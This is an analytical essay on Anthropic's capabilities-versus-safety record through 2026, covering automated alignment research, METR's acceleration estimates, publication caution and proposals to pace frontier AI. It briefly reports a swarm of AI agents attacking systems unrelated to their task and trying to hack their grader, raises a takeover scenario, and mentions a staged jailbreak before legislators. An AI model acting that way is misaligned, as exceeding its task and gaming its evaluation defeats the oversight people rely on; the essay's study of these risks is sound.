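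Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI can do safety research. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

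Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. But the comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

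It is less clear how well this works on commercial models. In Anthropic's April experiment, the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues had more success in August, when Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to raise the alignment score of an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

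All these tasks came with an automatic score, which much of alignment research lacks. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, a skill that is harder to check. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. But it reached 69% on pairs written for different research questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could match people.

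Poor judgement could make the research misleading, which is worse than making it slow. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated alignment research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned a model when they had not.

The best evidence on capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and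 including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers, a reason that at least fits its stated policy on capabilities research.

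Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the speed-up is below 50%. He uses a model in which progress depends on research labour L, whether human or AI, and on the computing power C available for experiments:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

In this model, doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. If Anthropic bought more computing power as AI made its researchers more productive, some of the increase is due to the computing power. But Tadepalli expects that purchase because AI made it worthwhile, so AI would still be an indirect cause.

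Both METR and Chen and colleagues draw their evidence largely from tasks with clear answers. AI seems to help most where researchers can check results easily, which probably favours capabilities. Anthropic itself says that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures appear only in long runs that are expensive to repeat.

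Baig and colleagues give the main reason to automate safety research anyway, which is that it might become necessary if automated AI development outpaces efforts to reduce its risks. This is a persuasive reason for a company to use a model it already has for safety research, but a less persuasive reason to build a stronger one, because the stronger model would also speed up the development that safety researchers are trying to keep up with.

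### Where the two sides disagree

Critics and defenders also disagree about what would have happened anyway. Christiano said he puts more weight on underlying forces, while Habryka sees technology as more dependent on particular events. Another commenter argued that if RLHF was bound to arrive, Christiano's work on it had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. That is reasonable, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. Anthropic's defenders can't say that later safety methods would have been impossible without RLHF and also dismiss its commercial effects as inevitable.

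People also disagree about how large the acceleration was and how much it matters. Christiano thinks most useful safety work will happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he considers the loss of a few weeks in 2023 minor. He also expects that slowing AI early would make later progress faster and more abrupt. Those weeks matter more to critics who want developers to understand today's models before building larger ones.

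The hardest question is whether the research improves safety more than it improves capabilities. A method can speed up AI and still be worthwhile if it makes AI sufficiently safer, but nobody in these disputes has measured both effects on the same scale. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Chen and colleagues measured reductions in ten known faults, mostly in small models, but did not estimate how much faster people are learning to control the strongest ones.

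## Caution about publication and release, and the record since

Anthropic said in 2023 that it had kept some of its research secret and held back some of its models because it worried about speeding up AI.

### What Anthropic said it would hold back

Anthropic says in *Core Views* that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research and that it aims to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" even when it publishes nothing. It gives Claude as an example. The company trained the first version in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude because, it said, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

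Demonstrating a model can spur rivals on without revealing any method. When Anthropic posted its summary of *Core Views* on LessWrong, Jack Clark, who led its policy team, said that whenever he showed Claude to policymakers, he also broke its safeguards in front of them. He recalled getting Claude, in front of a group of members of Congress, to play along with a question about making rabies airborne.

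Readers disagreed about whether holding Claude back had helped. One gave Anthropic credit for not releasing it before ChatGPT, when doing so would probably have brought in a lot of investment. Another believed that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude's abilities anyway, and guessed there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. Anthropic did give up the chance to be first, though, so in this case it acted on its caution.

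Another reader pointed out that much of Claude's usefulness came from RLHF and from the version of it that uses AI feedback. If Anthropic had withheld Claude for fear of speeding up the field, the same fear should have applied to its published research on those methods. The reader suggested withholding some alignment research too, and perhaps some interpretability research. Researchers at Stanford had just published Hyena, a network design meant to process long texts with much less computation than the standard one. They cited Anthropic's interpretability papers and said their work would have been impossible without progress in that field.

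An Anthropic staff member replied that the company considers no research area "blanket safe to publish". It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and formally reviews hard cases for infohazards, meaning information that could do harm if it spread. The staff member declined to say what Anthropic regards as safe to publish, saying that discussing it in detail would be irresponsible.

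This rule is more careful than the one in *Core Views* because it also covers alignment research. But outsiders can't tell how strict it is, because they see only the papers that Anthropic approved and don't know how many it rejected.

Anthropic's RLHF paper probably spurred rivals less than a polished public assistant would have, since OpenAI was already selling models trained with human feedback. This defence of publishing is weaker for Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published before most people could use Claude.

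Bai and colleagues also argued in their RLHF paper for sharing alignment data openly, and Anthropic released human comparisons it had collected. Open data lets other developers train safer models without paying for their own labels, and lets outsiders see what the raters rewarded. But about half of the first batch of comparisons concerned helpfulness, the quality that customers pay for, so developers could also use the data to make better products.

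### The dispute over pushing the frontier

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the public safety commitments that *Core Views* had promised. The policy sets AI Safety Levels, which require stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed to pause if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready.

That commitment concerned danger and didn't limit how far Anthropic could get ahead of its competitors. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and described the largest version, Opus, as an advance on the frontier. Critics objected that the company's leaders had said they wouldn't advance the frontier.

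The public statements that critics cite describe a strategy but don't specify how long Anthropic would follow it, so they fall short of a promise. In Anthropic's early years, one of its leaders said that the company shouldn't race ahead, build models far bigger than other organisations' or stir up hype, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". *Core Views* explained that Anthropic released Claude when it did because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

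The stronger claim rests on people's memories of private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly left a conversation with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier. The writer Gwern spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, release only its second-best ones, and let someone else move first. One critic reports that a former executive of FTX, another early investor, had the same impression. In the 2023 discussion of *Core Views*, a reader recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race.

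Employees later told a critic that this had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been a priority at the time. This account is also a recollection of a private conversation. An employee who joined in 2021 responded to a different critical essay, writing that many of its factual claims were wrong and that commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. Other defenders argue that if everyone who worries about AI risk avoided frontier work, less careful people would do it and progress would slow only a little.

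The recollections agree closely, and the first two generations of Claude fit them, since Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4. So Anthropic's leaders probably described such a strategy. Nobody has published their exact words, so it is unclear whether they promised to keep to it. The critics have a stronger case when they complain that Anthropic changed course without clearly saying so.

Anthropic almost certainly did change course. Its strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. These scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on figures that Anthropic released in December. The comparison slightly favours Claude because Anthropic tested it in its best internal configuration. But Anthropic wouldn't have the leading public model if it waited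 for others to catch up before each release.

### From pausing alone to pacing together

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. The change is consistent with its argument that a careful developer who stops alone leaves frontier development to others. One critic acknowledged that Anthropic might say it had followed the amendment process it set out in advance, but doubted that a policy means much if the company can change it whenever it becomes too burdensome.

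The doubt is fair. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and the commitment was also Anthropic's best answer to people who said it would keep scaling no matter what it learned. Anthropic now publishes many of its safety plans as goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "subject to change". In May 2026, for example, it moved the deadline for one security goal from 15 May to 30 September. It announced the change and gave its reasons, so outsiders can follow such revisions, but a goal restrains a company less than a rule about when to stop.

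By September, Amodei (2026) wanted AI companies to slow down together, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

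He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

Amodei also wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment with them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is in tension with *Core Views*, which said that year that Anthropic must make every effort to keep safety research from accelerating dangerous deployments. The two positions are compatible, since declining to speed AI up is different from slowing it down. But if extra time was worth so little in 2023, Anthropic gained little by being careful about what it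 published and released then. Critics who wanted developers to understand GPT-4 before building anything larger would dispute that extra time was worth so little.

In the sequel of 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation with a "speed limit". A developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. This would restrict the developer's internal use of the model, which delaying its release does not. When Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022, the model had little influence on the pace of AI unless word of it got out, but a private model can now speed up its developer's research for months before any customer sees it.

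Anthropic also took some steps voluntarily. It agreed to try a 14-day waiting period and postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated what these measures would achieve, using a model of AI progress built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project:

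| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The last figure is so small because research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low, and he stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. For that wait, he also generously assumed that it would apply to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Even so, the estimates suggest that Anthropic's voluntary measures do much less than the law it is asking for. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate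 an international slowdown.

Other critics object to Anthropic's position in the race. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning and preparing to sell shares, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision on pausing. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter. The signers included accelerationists as well as safety researchers, so the total is weak evidence of how many people want Anthropic to slow down.

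Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in his essay twelve days after the statement. He admits to many mistakes but says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", which means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. For example, job candidates tell the companies they turn down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and those companies then take more interest in those practices.

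Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but argues that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its safety standards are too low to justify the trade-off. He notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still raise standards. This weakens the case for leading, though Amodei thinks the leader has more influence.

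Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Unlike the old commitment to pause, this assurance includes no test outsiders could use to tell when it applies.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

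METR, the nonprofit that had estimated Anthropic's acceleration, finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees with Anthropic that those models posed little risk of catastrophe.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with the fuller private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The public statement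 was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it.

Anthropic also redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report on the acceleration, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, say where they depended on redacted evidence, and list in general terms what it could and couldn't discuss. It reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers lack the most important material for reaching their own view.

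These redactions are the best evidence that Anthropic still follows its 2023 rule on publishing capabilities work. They also show the rule's drawback, since withholding information that might help competitors also hides how fast Anthropic is moving. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the secrecy comes from concern about safety. Any company would want to keep such details from its competitors, and Anthropic gives protecting intellectual property as one reason for the redactions in its safety roadmap.

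Anthropic has become more open in other respects. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. The evaluators who now work inside the company are supposed to monitor measures like these. That gives a few outsiders a much better view than anyone had in 2023, although the public still depends on what Anthropic lets the evaluators report.

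On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which AI companies rarely share, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, and lower is better. The data include three unreleased models, according to 机器之心. The latest, from November, had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and scored about seven points higher on the capability index, at 186.3. Anthropic therefore still holds back its strongest models, as it did in 2022, but now it tells its rivals roughly how good they are. Publishing the data fits the letter of the 2023 rule because they don't include methods, but it fits less well with Anthropic's earlier caution about demonstrations. One reader had warned in 2023 that knowing something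 is possible is often most of what a competitor needs.

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that companies agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that they would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan thinks loss is a useful research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the capability index (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that developers could very easily make their loss look worse, and that a limit would push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

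His objection is also relevant to Anthropic's distinction between capabilities and alignment research. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A limit on this stage will therefore also restrict some alignment training, but exempting alignment training gives developers a reason to relabel other work as alignment.

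Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would survive such relabelling. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to sort every activity correctly, so they would much rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let work that speeds up AI escape the limit. Anthropic's 2023 categories take the opposite approach to RLHF, classing it as alignment.
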